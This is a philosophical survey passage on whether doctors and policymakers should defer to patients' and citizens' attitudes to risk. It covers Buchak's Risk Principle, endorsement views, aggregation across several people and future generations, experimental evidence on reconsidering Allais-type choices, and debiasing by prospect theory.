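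State neutrality is harder to apply. A government might avoid imposing any one way of pursuing ends, just as it avoids imposing ends, but it has to evaluate risky programmes somehow. Health economists often measure the value of QALYs without reference to risk and then maximise the average. Thoma points out that this applies risk neutrality to everyone, whatever their actual attitudes. A department that worked this way would rank Treatment 2 above Treatment 1 even if every patient preferred Treatment 1, so it wouldn't be neutral between cautious and bold citizens. Tobey Scharding argues that honouring each person's attitude separately would be unworkable, and proposes that a public risk is justifiable if someone with the population's average attitude to risk would accept it.

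### If the caution is a mistake

On the quasi-epistemic view, the patient has misjudged what Treatment 2 is worth, and concern for her good gives the doctor a reason to use the correct figure. Respect for her autonomy gives him little reason to repeat her mistake. Similarly, if a friend asks you to drive her to the station but writes down the wrong street, you should still take her to the station.

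The case is different if she is awake, or if she left an instruction knowing the odds. People have authority over some decisions even when they make them badly, and a competent adult can refuse an operation for a poor reason. As with Mill's man on the damaged bridge, making sure that she knows the facts is easier to justify than overriding her once she does. The doctor may explain why he thinks she has undervalued Treatment 2, but this doesn't entitle him to impose it. Even if her attitude to risk is mistaken, he needs a further premise about who has authority over the decision to conclude that others may correct it. He would also need such a premise to conclude that a rational attitude is owed deference, or that an instrumental one may be overridden.

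| If the attitude is | Wellbeing | Evidence of her good | Autonomy | State neutrality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A desire about chances | Supports deference, though Cibinel's pain case counts against it | Supports deference | Supports deference | Supports deference |
| An instrumental strategy | No support | Only as a clue to values she hasn't mentioned | Only if it matters to her, or she has asked others to follow it | Doubtful |
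| A policy of the will or a character trait | No support | Only as a clue to values she hasn't mentioned | Some support, less if she would accept a bolder agent | Some support |
| An error | Supports correction | Supports correction | Protects her own choices but gives others no reason to copy the error | Little support |

The case for deference thus depends more on what a risk attitude is than on which reason for deference we prefer. Thoma adds that one person may have both kinds of attitude at once, and that a doctor would struggle to tell them apart. If the patient dislikes the 10% chance itself and is also cautious in how she pursues more years of life, the doctor may have to defer more to the dislike than to the caution, although both lead her to choose Treatment 1.

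### Being more cautious for others than they would be

Even if the patient's attitude deserves some respect, the doctor might think he is entitled to be more careful with her life than she would be. Bovens (2014), in *Concerns for the Poorly Off in Ordering Risky Prospects*, defends this view for policymakers. Bovens argues that good people can usually accept losing a gamble they took for themselves, but find it harder to get over losing one they took for someone else. They are therefore permitted, but not required, to choose more cautiously than the affected person would.

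The extra caution comes on top of the person's own. Suppose a fully informed and rational person is indifferent between a certain 10 and an even chance of 16 or 4, on a scale of utilities that already reflects his risk attitude. One of Bovens's formulas for a moderately cautious planner values the gamble at

(½ × √16 + ½ × √4)² = 9

If the safe option were worth 9.5, the person would prefer the gamble, but the planner would give him the safe option.

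Thoma replies that if the planner's distress matters, it should count among the outcomes of the choice, like anyone else's. But then the planner is no longer choosing purely on the other person's behalf. To support Bovens's conclusion, the distress would have to be a sign that the planner is entitled to choose the risk attitude. It is then unclear why the planner may only be more cautious and never bolder, since a doctor might equally feel unable to deny a patient her only chance of a decent life.

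This reply seems right, and Bovens's observation supports a more modest conclusion. A doctor who can't bear to take risks with someone else's life has a reason to hand the case to a colleague if he can, but it is less clear that he has a reason to give the cautious treatment to a patient who is willing to take risks.

Experiments don't show that people are generally more cautious when deciding for others. *Do our risk preferences change when we make decisions for others* (Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney, 2019) combined 78 results from 49 studies with 7,576 participants. On average, people took as much risk for others as for themselves, but the difference varied with the kind of decision and how researchers framed it. Another meta-analysis, *Decision making for others involving risk* (Polman and Wu, 2020), also found shifts towards caution in some settings and towards risk in others. Medical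 decisions fit Bovens's description best, because in them people tend to accept less risk for others than for themselves.

Polman and Wu also found that people's predictions of what others would choose were only weakly related to what they chose for them. If people felt bound to defer, their predictions and choices should match more closely. Thoma notes that, of the three rules, only the permissive one avoids the conclusion that people regularly fail in their duty when they choose for others. This is weak support for the permissive rule, since people regularly fail in many duties. The mismatch could also arise because people don't trust their predictions, and someone who sets aside a guess about a stranger's risk attitude might still follow a clear instruction.

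### When nobody knows the person's attitude

Emergency doctors often have no instruction and no record of how a patient usually chooses. Under Buchak's *Risk Principle*, someone choosing for another person should use that person's own attitude to risk if they know it, and otherwise the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable.

"Reasonable" is narrower than "rational" here. Buchak (2017), in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, gives the example of a woman who never drives because she might have an accident, and so misses out on many good things. Her preferences may be consistent, but she gives too much importance to the worst case. Mogensen reports Buchak's rough suggestion that it isn't unreasonable to care five times as much about the worse half of the possible results as about the better half, but that it would be unreasonable to care much more than that, so r(½) can be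 as low as about 1/6.

Buchak supports the principle with an example in which an acquaintance has either a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would cure a spasm but make a pulled muscle intensely painful. Ice would leave moderate pain from a spasm and mild pain from a pulled muscle. Buchak thinks that if you don't know how your acquaintance feels about risk, you should use ice unless a pulled muscle is very unlikely.

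With a risk function of the form r(p) = pˣ, Buchak's limit corresponds to an exponent of about 2.58. Someone with that function values Treatment 2 at

−18 + 18 × 0.9²·⁵⁸ ≈ −4.3

A doctor who follows the principle would therefore give an unknown patient Treatment 1 even if the patient were certain to lose four years as a result, more than twice the average loss from Treatment 2. This is much harder to accept than using ice on a sore muscle.

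Nor can he say he is doing what is best for her. If the reasonable attitudes run from risk neutrality to this limit, they favour different treatments whenever she would lose between 1.8 and 4.3 years with Treatment 1. On Nebel and Buchak's account, it is then indeterminate which treatment is better for her. So the principle has to rest on what he could justify to her afterwards. Buchak originally defended it by arguing that a reasonable person could fault someone for taking too much risk on her behalf, but not for choosing too cautiously within reasonable limits. However, a risk-neutral patient who woke up to find she had lost four years to avoid an average loss of 1.8 would have good reason to complain.

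In the abstract of the *Jack Smart Lecture*, given in Canberra in July 2026, Buchak now writes that the principle "lacks justification and contains a puzzling asymmetry". The puzzle is why it is wrong to expose someone to a risk without her consent but permissible to deny her the chance of an equally large benefit. Buchak's answer links choosing for one person to dividing benefits among several. At a conference earlier that month, Buchak (2026) proposed a single framework of this kind for both known and unknown risk attitudes.

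The link comes from an interpretation of the risk function that Buchak described in 2017. In it, each possible result of a gamble belongs to a possible future self, and a cautious person gives more weight to the selves who would do worse. If we should give priority to badly off people when we distribute benefits, perhaps we should also give priority to an unconscious patient's worse-off future selves. Denying a benefit to a self who is doing well would then matter less than imposing an equal loss on one who is doing badly.

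But only one of the patient's future selves will ever exist. When a policy harms one person to benefit another, the person harmed gets nothing in return, whereas a patient given Treatment 2 bears the risk but also has the 90% chance of keeping all her years. Thoma also argues that if fairness among possible selves justifies caution when the patient's attitude is unknown, a defender needs to explain why it doesn't also justify caution when the doctor knows she is bold.

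In 2017, Buchak also used a principle about taking risks for others to argue that we should give priority to the worse off. If the case for that priority is now used to support the principle, someone who doubts both has no independent reason to accept either. Buchak describes the two as mutually supporting, which may satisfy people who already find both plausible.

Other philosophers disagree about whether caution is the right default. Julian Jonker argues that people's vulnerability, for instance in poor countries that receive development aid, strengthens the case for caution. Lisa Hecht argues that vulnerability can sometimes justify a gamble. On her view, a benevolent chooser may take a risk that might lift someone above the level of a minimally decent life if the safe option would certainly leave them below it.

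In a Princeton thesis, *Taking Risks on Behalf of Others*, Zhou (2026) defers to people's risk attitudes when they are known, but replaces the single default with several. For rare decisions, someone choosing for a few people may use any reasonable attitude, while someone choosing for many must avoid risk. For decisions that come up often, Zhou requires maximising expected utility. A hospital treating hundreds of patients whose attitudes it didn't know would then give them all Treatment 2. It would have to explain to the unlucky tenth of those patients why the total should decide their treatment.

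### Deferring to several people at once

When a choice affects more than one person, deference can conflict with caring only about how well off people are. Cibinel shows this with two people who have the same moderate illness. Their welfare is 0 if they stay ill, 5 if they partially recover and 10 if they are fully cured. One medicine will cure one of them and leave the other ill, with each equally likely to be cured, so the result is either (10, 0) or (0, 10). The other medicine guarantees partial recovery for both, so the result is (5, 5).

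Suppose both people are risk-seeking and prefer the gamble. Each is rational, cares only about her own welfare, and has the same evidence as the person choosing for them. Deference then implies that the gamble is better. But a gamble can be better only if at least one of its possible outcomes is better than the outcome of the alternative. Since (10, 0) and (0, 10) differ only in who gets the cure, they are equally good, so both must be better than (5, 5).

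Suppose instead that both are risk-averse and prefer the safe medicine. By the same reasoning, (5, 5) must be better than (10, 0) and (0, 10). The amounts of welfare are the same as before, but the ranking of the results has reversed. If we defer to unanimous preferences, how good a result is must depend on something besides welfare.

Cibinel considers two ways of accepting this conclusion. One is the *Risk-Priority View*, on which we add up people's welfare after adjusting each person's figures for her risk attitude. For example, 2, 5 and 10 units of welfare might count at face value for a risk-neutral person, but as 3, 5 and 8 for a cautious one. If we could give 10 units to one of them, we should then choose the risk-neutral person, but if we could give only 2, we should choose the cautious one. This seems arbitrary, because neither choice involves any risk. Cibinel has since defended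 the view in a paper that PhilPeople lists as forthcoming in *Economics and Philosophy*.

Under the *Unanimity Rule*, a result's value depends on whether everyone preferred the act that led to it. If everyone prefers a gamble and it leaves them all badly off, the rule ranks that result above anything the rejected option could have produced, even a result in which everyone does very well. Cibinel proves that any theory that keeps both deference to unanimous preferences and the link between acts and their results has at least one of two problems. Either risk attitudes affect how we should divide benefits when there is no risk, or two results can differ in value even though each person is equally well off in both.

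One could also stop deferring to people's risk attitudes in these cases. For someone who regards risk attitudes as instrumental, welfare was never a reason to defer to them, so it isn't surprising that deference and welfare conflict. Autonomy may still be a reason to defer, but one then has to weigh it against people's welfare.

Mogensen bases a version of the conflict on Allais's choices. One option gives Afryea the certain million (L4) and Beom-seok a 10% chance of $5 million (L1). The other gives Afryea the gamble that might pay nothing (L3) and Beom-seok an 11% chance of $1 million (L2). Both people have Allais's preferences, so they prefer the option with L4 and L1. But when one draw settles both people's lotteries, we can match the tickets so that, whichever ticket is drawn, the two options produce the same pair of prizes. On some tickets, the options differ only in who gets which prize.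 Someone who cares only about how good the results are, and treats people impartially, has no reason to prefer either option. Mogensen concludes that respect for risk attitudes belongs in a moral theory concerned with what we can justify to each person, not in one concerned only with good results.

A planner could avoid the conflict by combining everyone's risk functions into one and applying it to total welfare. Pettigrew has proposed this, with extra weight for the more cautious. But suppose Afryea and Beom-seok each have r(p) = p² and can either keep 5 units of welfare each or toss a coin that gives one of them 11 and the other nothing. The toss is certain to raise total welfare from 10 to 11, so Pettigrew's method recommends it. Yet each values the toss at only 0.25 × 11 = 2.75 and would rather keep 5. The recommendation may be defensible as a way to increase total welfare, but Mogensen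 argues that it can't be justified by respect for their attitudes to risk.

### People who may never exist

Buchak extends the Risk Principle to future generations, arguing that because we don't know their risk attitudes, we should be very cautious in decisions that mainly affect them, such as those about climate change. Pettigrew uses similar premises to argue that someone who wants to maximise total welfare and must be highly cautious may have to prefer that humanity die out, because its survival is a gamble that could go terribly wrong.

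Mogensen argues that respect for people's risk attitudes can't support such conclusions, because our choices affect who will exist. We can work out what a gamble is worth to Afryea only if she has a level of welfare in every possible outcome. Mogensen holds that if she never exists in some outcomes, she has no level of welfare in them, not even zero, so we can't calculate what the gamble is worth to her.

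We might try to repair it by calculating what the gamble is worth to each person given a particular population, adding up those values, and then applying the risk function again across the possible populations. Mogensen describes a case with three equally likely states in which this method goes wrong. Two gambles are identical except that in one state the second adds a person, Csaba, who has a life worth living and a welfare of 1. With r(p) = p² for everyone, the method values the gamble without him at about 6.7 and the gamble with him at about 4.6. With Csaba added, the same three people exist in two of the states. The method merges those states and applies caution twice, much as merging outcomes changed the value of a gamble in Thoma and Weisberg's example.

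Mogensen is willing to treat the interests of people who might never exist as part of a more impersonal side of morality, and to defer only to people who will exist whatever we do. Respect for individual risk attitudes would then have little bearing on choices about the distant future.

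## Whether people stand by their risk attitudes on reflection

The doctor may never work out whether his patient's caution is a desire, a strategy or an error, but if she is awake, he can ask her whether she approves of it. A person *endorses* a risk attitude when she approves of it on reflection. If others should follow the attitudes she endorses and ignore those she rejects, the doctor can decide what to do without first settling what a risk attitude is.

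### Following the attitude a patient wants to have

Makins proposes a rule of this kind for medicine. Doctors widely accept that they should go by their patients' values when they compare health outcomes. Makins argues that two of the usual reasons for this, autonomy and wellbeing, also apply to attitudes to risk. A doctor who tries to make the choice his patient would have made has to use her attitude to risk, because she would have used it. And if getting the outcomes she prefers is good for her, facing the risks she prefers should be good for her too. The rule would change what some doctors do, since several studies have found that doctors' own attitudes to risk affect their clinical decisions.

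Makins considers two objections. First, if Buchak is right that a risk attitude isn't a desire, it may be more like a style of making decisions. Some people decide quickly and others agonise, but nobody expects a doctor to agonise because his patient would have. The second objection concerns patients who dislike their own attitudes. One always plays safe with her health and wishes she didn't, because she misses benefits she could get only by taking risks. Another habitually takes risks and thinks himself foolhardy. It seems wrong for a doctor to follow either patient's attitude.

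Makins proposes that doctors follow the risk attitude the patient wants to have. A doctor would then be bolder for the first patient and more careful for the second. The proposal is also meant to answer Buchak's point, since people can have desires about their risk attitudes even if those attitudes aren't desires themselves.

Makins thinks this version fits the reasons for deference better than the simple one. Some philosophers, including Gerald Dworkin, understand autonomy as the capacity to reflect on one's desires and accept them or try to change them. Concern for wellbeing also favours this version. A smoker who is trying to quit may badly want a cigarette, but his wish to be rid of the craving is a better guide to what is good for him.

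The solution works well for people who disown their attitudes, but it only partly answers Buchak's point. The patient might wish she decided quickly, but that wouldn't give her doctor a reason to hurry. Likewise, wanting to have a risk attitude is different from wanting others to use it, so the doctor still has to ask how she wants him to choose for her.

He also needs to know how much she would like her attitude to risk to change. Suppose her risk function is r(p) = p² and she wishes she were less cautious. With r(p) = p¹·⁵, she would value Treatment 2 at about −2.63 and still prefer Treatment 1. She would prefer Treatment 2 only if her exponent were below about 1.12, which is close to risk neutrality. Few patients could say what exponent they want, but she could say which treatment she would choose if she were only as cautious as she would like to be.

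### Doubts about endorsement in medicine

Several commentators in the *Journal of Medical Ethics* question whether doctors could apply the rule. A patient may never have told anyone that she would like to be bolder, and a doctor can't ask her if she is unconscious. It is also unclear where reflection should stop. The patient might wish she were bolder, suspect she wishes it only because her brothers tease her, and want to be rid of the wish. Critics add that the rule is more paternalistic than it looks. Most people seldom reflect on their attitude to risk, so a doctor who respects only the attitudes they have reflected on could ignore much of what they ordinarily prefer.

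The worry about where reflection stops is the least serious of these in practice, because people usually stop after a step or two and the doctor can go by the view his patient holds then. Whether the rule is paternalistic depends on whether it counts attitudes that patients do endorse or attitudes that they would endorse, and Makins writes of both. If only actual endorsement counts, the rule gives no guidance about most patients. If hypothetical endorsement counts, the rule covers everyone, but the doctor has to guess the result of reflection that never took place, and he could easily imagine that the patient would have come round to his own view. It would be safer to follow the attitude she shows in her choices unless she has disowned it.

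Obsessive-compulsive disorder is a hard case even for that version. Many people with the disorder judge their own precautions excessive, much like the patient who wishes she didn't always play safe. But recent research leaves it unclear how far their attitudes to risk are irrational, so a doctor can't simply assume he should set those attitudes aside.

*Deference to patients' risk attitudes is contingent on medical norms* (2023) also points out that the law requires British doctors to involve patients in decisions and get their consent before treating them. Beforehand, the doctor mostly decides which options to offer. If the patient is conscious, the rule would therefore mean that the doctor should not leave Treatment 1 off the list just because its average is worse.

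*What about the reasonableness of patients' risk attitudes?* (2023) raises the deeper objection that Makins ignores the possibility of an objective measure of health that conflicts with what patients prefer. Suppose a patient has r(p) = p⁵ and is proud of it. She values Treatment 2 at about −7.4, so she would accept a certain loss of seven years to avoid a one-in-ten chance of losing 18. Her pride is good evidence that the attitude is really hers, but it doesn't make the attitude reasonable.

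Makins notes that people generally have the right to make unwise or irrational choices about their own treatment, but leaves open whether a doctor choosing for a patient should follow an irrational preference. In a reply to the commentaries, Makins maintained that both autonomy and wellbeing support following the attitudes that patients endorse. That is plausible for ordinary caution, but autonomy and wellbeing may well conflict for the patient who would give up seven years, and the doctor can't determine which matters more from the patient's endorsement.

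The rule also assumes that reflection gives a reasonably stable answer. Experimenters have tested this by asking people to reconsider choices that violate expected utility theory.

### Hearing the case against one's choice

When Allais presented his lotteries to Savage at a conference in Paris in 1952, Savage made the common pair of choices, which violated his own sure-thing principle. On reflection he reversed one of his preferences, and he later described this as correcting an error.

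In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested whether other people would do the same. They gave 29 people a version of Allais's choices, showed each person an argument for the answers they hadn't given, and let them choose again. Violating the principle remained the most common pattern. In a second experiment, participants read arguments for both sides before they chose. They found the argument against the principle more convincing, but most followed the principle when they chose between Allais's lotteries. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) call these results puzzling in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*.

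The first of these samples was tiny, and its choices were hypothetical. Experimenters at the University of Osnabrück have since repeated that test with 147 people and real payments. At first, 60 participants violated the principle and 87 respected it. The violators then read an argument for the principle, and 32 (53%) switched to respecting it. Those who had respected it read an argument for Allais's choices, and 31 (36%) switched to those choices. Two more switched to the opposite violation, which neither argument supported. In the end, 61 people violated the principle, one more than at the start.

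Reading an argument moved people in both directions, so the changes are hard to describe as the correction of an error. Many of these people probably had no settled view and found the argument in front of them convincing. Thirty-one people moved from respecting the principle to Allais's pattern and 16 moved the other way, so the experimenters thought Allais's argument was more persuasive. The counts don't establish this, because more than twice as many people started out respecting the principle as started out with Allais's pattern.

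The participants who didn't change their choices are more informative. After reading the case against their choices, 54 people still respected the principle and 28 still violated it. Some of the 28 may not have understood the argument, but if even half of them did, a sizeable minority of people stand by choices that violate expected utility theory.

### Accepting a rule and then breaking it

People may respond differently to a rule if they consider it before they know which of their choices break it. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) asked 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University, which rules they wanted their choices to follow. A participant could have a rule determine her choices between lotteries or choose for herself. She then made 33 choices between lotteries that the experimenters had picked because people often break the rules when choosing between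 them. Whenever her choices broke a rule she had accepted, she was shown the conflict. She could change her choices, drop the rule or leave both as they were.

The rules included *transitivity*, which requires someone who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. Two others are more closely connected with risk. Under *independence*, if you prefer one lottery to another, you should still prefer it after mixing each, in the same proportion, with a third. *Branch independence* is essentially the sure-thing principle, that what two lotteries have in common shouldn't affect which you prefer. Allais's choices violate both independence and branch independence.

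Participants accepted the rules about 85% of the time and deliberately unattractive opposites of the rules only about 10% of the time, so they weren't agreeing to everything. But people who accepted a rule broke it about as often as people who didn't. The table shows how participants dealt with conflicts between the rules they accepted and their choices. It also includes a later online experiment with 500 college-educated Americans, which focused on independence and its opposite.

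| Rule | Conflicts | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six rules | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Branch independence | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Independence (online) | 471 | 31% | 24% | 40% |
| Opposite of independence (online) | 216 | 31% | 22% | 41% |

(In the remaining cases, participants changed something but ended up with another conflict, or changed both the choices and the rule.)

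Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that violations of these rules are often mistakes by people's own standards. The top row supports them, but Buchak's theory also requires some of the rules in that row. For example, someone who follows risk-weighted expected utility never has intransitive preferences, so the fact that other people corrected their intransitive preferences is no reason to think that this person's caution is a mistake.

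The evidence about independence is weaker. In the laboratory, when participants' choices conflicted with it, they changed their choices to fit the rule in only a third of cases. They did so more often for branch independence, in 12 of 22 cases, and nobody dropped that rule. This looks more like Savage's change of mind, but all 22 conflicts came from a single question.

In the last two rows, people who had accepted the opposite of independence changed their choices to fit it just as often as others did to fit independence. They can't all have been discovering the correct principle, and many were probably trying to be consistent with what they had said earlier. Only a quarter of the online participants accepted the opposite rule, and those who had understood the instructions poorly were more likely to accept it. Still, the comparison means that the number of people who revise their choices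 doesn't measure how many made a mistake.

Online participants who scored below average on a test of careful reasoning changed their choices to fit independence in 36% of cases and dropped the rule in 17%. Those who scored above average did the two about equally often (27% and 30%). This is also evidence that violating independence isn't a plain blunder, since we would expect careful reasoners to correct a blunder more often.

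People who leave a conflict unresolved don't necessarily endorse their conflicting choices either. Nielsen and Rehbeck suspect that many participants got tired. In a version of the experiment with more conflicts, participants left 33% of the first ones unresolved and 65% of the last ones.

Benjamin and colleagues suggest that people also accepted these rules so readily because each rule was presented on its own. A rule presented this way is attractive because it is simple and logical, and nothing on the screen reminds people why they might want to break it, for example because they would regret giving up a sure thing. Slovic and Tversky's participants did see such reasons. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) describes both kinds of experiment as involving some sort of "education" or "preaching", and what people endorse seems to depend partly on which reasons they are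 shown.

Benjamin and colleagues describe an experiment in which Zachary Breig and Paul Feldman let people revise some of their earlier choices without mentioning any rules, which avoids telling people how they ought to choose. On a scale where 1 means complete consistency with expected utility theory, participants' average rose from 0.676 to 0.761, closing about a quarter of the gap to complete consistency.

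### Seeing the same choice twice

Benjamin and colleagues asked 596 Cornell students to imagine investing for retirement, where each investment would provide some yearly income from age 65. The students faced the same underlying choices in several formats. For example, they might see an investment first as a two-stage gamble and later as the equivalent one-stage gamble. The experimenters then showed each student pairs of their own answers side by side and asked whether it made sense to choose differently in the two situations. Two to four weeks later, 237 of the students returned and repeated the procedure.

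The students who came back had made 22.4% of the possible inconsistencies in their first answers, and 8.4% remained at the end. For intransitivities, the share fell from 38.1% to 5.3%. When the experimenters asked students to reconsider pairs of answers that were already consistent, the students changed them only 1.9% of the time, compared with 46.0% for inconsistent pairs. So the students weren't changing their answers merely because someone had asked about them.

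Participants in the study by Benjamin and colleagues may have sensed which answer the experimenters expected. They read on screen that they had chosen one option in one question "but" a different one in the other, and Benjamin and colleagues admit that the word "but" hints at a mistake. Almost no one reported trying to please the experimenters, although those who did might not admit it.

When the students made their answers consistent, 45.7% of the explanations they picked were that they had made a mistake at first, and 38.4% were that answering all the questions had changed what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues count both as support for the rules, because they think deliberation helped these students understand their preferences. That may be right, but a student who says the questions changed what she wanted isn't saying she had it wrong before. When students kept different answers,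 the most common explanation (56.8%) was that the situations really were different.

Reconsideration did not reduce one kind of inconsistency. Some students took a different risk depending on whether they had already turned down a safe investment, although under expected utility theory the rejected option shouldn't matter. The rate of this inconsistency was 13.9% at the start and 14.2% at the end. If those students meant what they chose, they have a desire that we could include in the description of the outcomes, much as the regret explanation does for Allais's choices. However, about as many of them became bolder after giving up the safe investment as became more cautious, so no simple theory of regret explains the result.

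The second visit also gives some evidence of stability. Students gave the same answers on both visits 68.1% of the time before reconsidering, and 72.2% of the time after reconsidering on each visit. Reflection therefore seems to have led them towards the same preferences on both visits, and not just towards preferences that were consistent with each other, but the improvement is small. A patient who thinks again at her doctor's request may still give a different answer a month later.

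### Consistent and still cautious

A person can make her choices consistent without becoming less cautious. If she has made Allais's choices, she can satisfy the sure-thing principle either by taking L3 instead of the safe million or by keeping the safe million and switching from L1 to the more cautious L2.

An experiment of this kind wouldn't even detect the patient's preference for Treatment 1. A single choice between two treatments can't violate independence, and it fits expected utility theory as long as losing 2 years has a utility above −1.8. To find an inconsistency, we need a second choice. Suppose that she has recovered, but her illness has a 10% chance of returning and she must book one of the treatments now. If she books Treatment 1, she has a 10% chance of losing 2 years. If she books Treatment 2, she has a 1% chance of losing 18. With r(p) = p², she values them as follows:

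- Treatment 1: −2 + 2 × 0.9² = −0.38
- Treatment 2: −18 + 18 × 0.99² = −0.36

She would book Treatment 2, although she would ask for Treatment 1 if she were already ill. These two preferences violate independence, and her doctor could show her the conflict. She might resolve it by choosing Treatment 2 both times, as a risk-neutral person would. But she might also choose Treatment 1 both times. That would satisfy independence but make her more cautious than before, because she would insist on safety even when the illness will probably never return.

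On the quasi-epistemic view, she should go by the average number of years, but her willingness to be consistent doesn't commit her to that. A critic of her caution must also assume that her utility must match her statement that all years count equally. Realists about utility accept that assumption, but none of these experiments tests it.

Nielsen and Rehbeck say that their experiment wasn't designed to show whether people become more or less risk-averse when they revise their choices. Benjamin and colleagues did look at this, and their students moved slightly towards riskier investments, by about 0.4 percentage points with each round of reconsideration. But when they fitted a statistical model to the choices, they found no clear change in average risk aversion, while random error fell by about 70%. Most of the students were fairly tolerant of risk, so on this interpretation many of their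 early cautious answers were mistakes, and correcting them made the students look more willing to take risks.

The students were not risk-neutral in the model's estimates, however. A student with the typical estimated attitude would value an even chance of $50,000 or $100,000 a year at about $72,000, which is $3,000 less than the average of the two amounts. We can't learn much more about neutrality from the model, because it assumes that everyone is at least slightly risk-averse and attributes all of that caution to a curved utility function. That explanation is sensible for retirement income, but it would not explain the caution of a patient who values every year of life equally.

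### The same patterns without risk

Some apparent caution might come from difficulty in working out what a gamble is worth. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, tested this by removing the risk. Participants valued ordinary lotteries, such as a 10% chance of $25, and riskless "mirrors" of them. The mirror of that lottery pays 10% of $25, or $2.50, for certain. People's attitudes to risk can't affect what a riskless payment is worth to them, so someone who values this mirror at $4 has made a mistake.

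Oprea compared how people value lotteries with how they value "mirrors", which pay a lottery's average payout with certainty. People's valuations departed from that average in much the same ways for both, and often to the same degree. The participants who made the largest errors with mirrors also tended to depart furthest from the average with lotteries. Oprea concludes that much of the behaviour described by the best-known psychological theories of risk comes from mistakes caused by complexity.

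These patterns include caution about unlikely losses, such as paying more than $1 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $100, an example from the blog Data Colada. A patient who overestimates a tenth of 18 years would refuse Treatment 2 even if she had no objection to risk.

Banki and colleagues dispute this finding in *Decisions under risk are decisions under complexity comment*. They re-analysed the data and found that the similarity between lotteries and mirrors came from the 75% of participants who got at least one comprehension question wrong. Those participants chose an option that was worse in every respect five to ten times as often as people in earlier studies. Banki and colleagues think a confusing design produced the result. If participants mistook the mirrors for lotteries, we would expect them to value both in the same way.

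In *Oprea response to Banki et al*, Oprea defends the findings and says Banki and colleagues did not address one of them. The link between participants' errors with mirrors and their departures from the average with lotteries is about as strong among those who made no errors in training. Oprea takes this as evidence that the same faulty shortcuts probably affect choices about lotteries "to some extent", which is a weaker claim than that the two are equivalent. The correlation suggests that some of what looks like a risk attitude is miscalculation, but we can't tell from it how much, and the same people could have both a poor grasp of percentages and a real dislike of risk. Other critics add that attitudes to risk may share features with other preferences and still be attitudes to risk.

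The dispute is about averages across many people, but the doctor can use the same method with one patient. *Improvability* (2026) notes that it is easier to find out that someone has misunderstood her options than that she has understood them and chosen badly. He can ask the patient to choose between losing 2 years for certain and losing a tenth of 18 years for certain. If she prefers to lose the 2 years, she has miscalculated, because a tenth of 18 is 1.8. He should then explain the arithmetic before he asks about Treatment 2 again.

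If she correctly prefers to lose a tenth of 18 years, he can remind her of both that answer and her request for Treatment 1, and ask whether she wants to change either. He should not imply that they conflict, since she may have a good reason for treating a certain loss of 1.8 years differently from a one-in-ten chance of losing 18. He could also give her the best case for each treatment and ask again a week later, if her condition allows the delay. If she still wants Treatment 1, he has about as much evidence as he is likely to get that she endorses her caution.

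## Removing risk attitudes from a person's preferences by formula

A doctor can't always discuss a choice with his patient, and a health department can't consult everyone its decisions affect, so some economists propose correcting people's choices by calculation. This *debiasing* means estimating a person's utilities from her choices and then recomputing what she should choose without her risk weighting. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker present the best-known version in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use of Expected Utility* (2001). They recommend it only when nobody can discuss the choices with the person herself.

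An analyst can measure someone's utilities by asking which sure amount is as good as a given gamble, or by asking which probability would make a gamble as good as a given sure amount. If people maximised expected utility, both methods would give the same utilities, but in practice the results differ systematically. Bleichrodt and colleagues used prospect theory to correct people's answers, and in their experiment the difference disappeared.

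### The procedure step by step

In cumulative prospect theory, which Tversky and Kahneman (1992) introduced, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a *reference point*, usually their present situation. A basic utility function measures how much each gain or loss matters to them. The model then makes two adjustments:

- *Loss aversion* means that losses count for more than gains of the same size. The model multiplies the basic utility of every loss by a number, λ, which was about 2.25 for Tversky and Kahneman's typical participant.
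- *Probability weighting* means that people give outcomes weights that differ from their probabilities. It works much as in Buchak's rule, but with separate weights for gains and losses.

Debiasing has four steps:

1. Observe the person's choices between gambles.
2. Find the basic utility function, the λ and the probability weights that together fit those choices best.
3. Keep the basic utility function, but set λ to 1 and replace the weights with the actual probabilities.
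4. Calculate the expected utility of each option and recommend the highest.

Bleichrodt and colleagues shorten the second step by using published estimates of loss aversion and probability weights. They therefore correct each person's preferences for the typical bias, which may be larger or smaller than that person's own.

Suppose the doctor can fit the model to his patient individually. The patient counts every year equally, so her basic utility for losing x years is −x. Suppose her λ is 2.25 and she weights probabilities as someone with r(p) = p² does, which gives the 10% chance of losing 18 years a weight of 0.19.

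| Option | Fitted model | After debiasing |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 2.25 × (−2) = −4.50 | −2.00 |
| Treatment 2 | 2.25 × 0.19 × (−18) = −7.70 | 0.1 × (−18) = −1.80 |

She asks for Treatment 1, but the formula selects Treatment 2. The change comes entirely from replacing 0.19 with 0.1. Loss aversion doesn't contribute, because λ multiplies both figures equally.

Loss aversion matters more if she already thinks of the two years as gone. Treatment 1 then changes nothing, while Treatment 2 offers a 90% chance of getting two years back and a 10% chance of losing another 16. In the fitted model, Treatment 2 is worth 0.81 × 2 − 2.25 × 0.19 × 16 = −5.22. Without loss aversion (λ = 1), it would be worth −1.42, so loss aversion makes her preference for Treatment 1 much stronger. After debiasing, Treatment 2 is worth 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 16 = 0.2, so it is again the recommended treatment.

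### The case that her ends are untouched

A doctor who follows the formula can say that he is only a means paternalist. The patient wants years of life, and he has changed only how she pursues them, since each year counts for as much after the calculation as it did before.

Thoma (2023), in *Merely Means Paternalist?*, explains why debiasing looks better than most attempts to correct people's choices. If someone picks whichever of fruit or cake is at the front of the cafeteria, her choices are inconsistent and don't show which she really wants, so anyone who steps in has to guess. Debiasing seems to avoid the guess, because the analyst gets a definite answer from a utility function based on the person's own choices.

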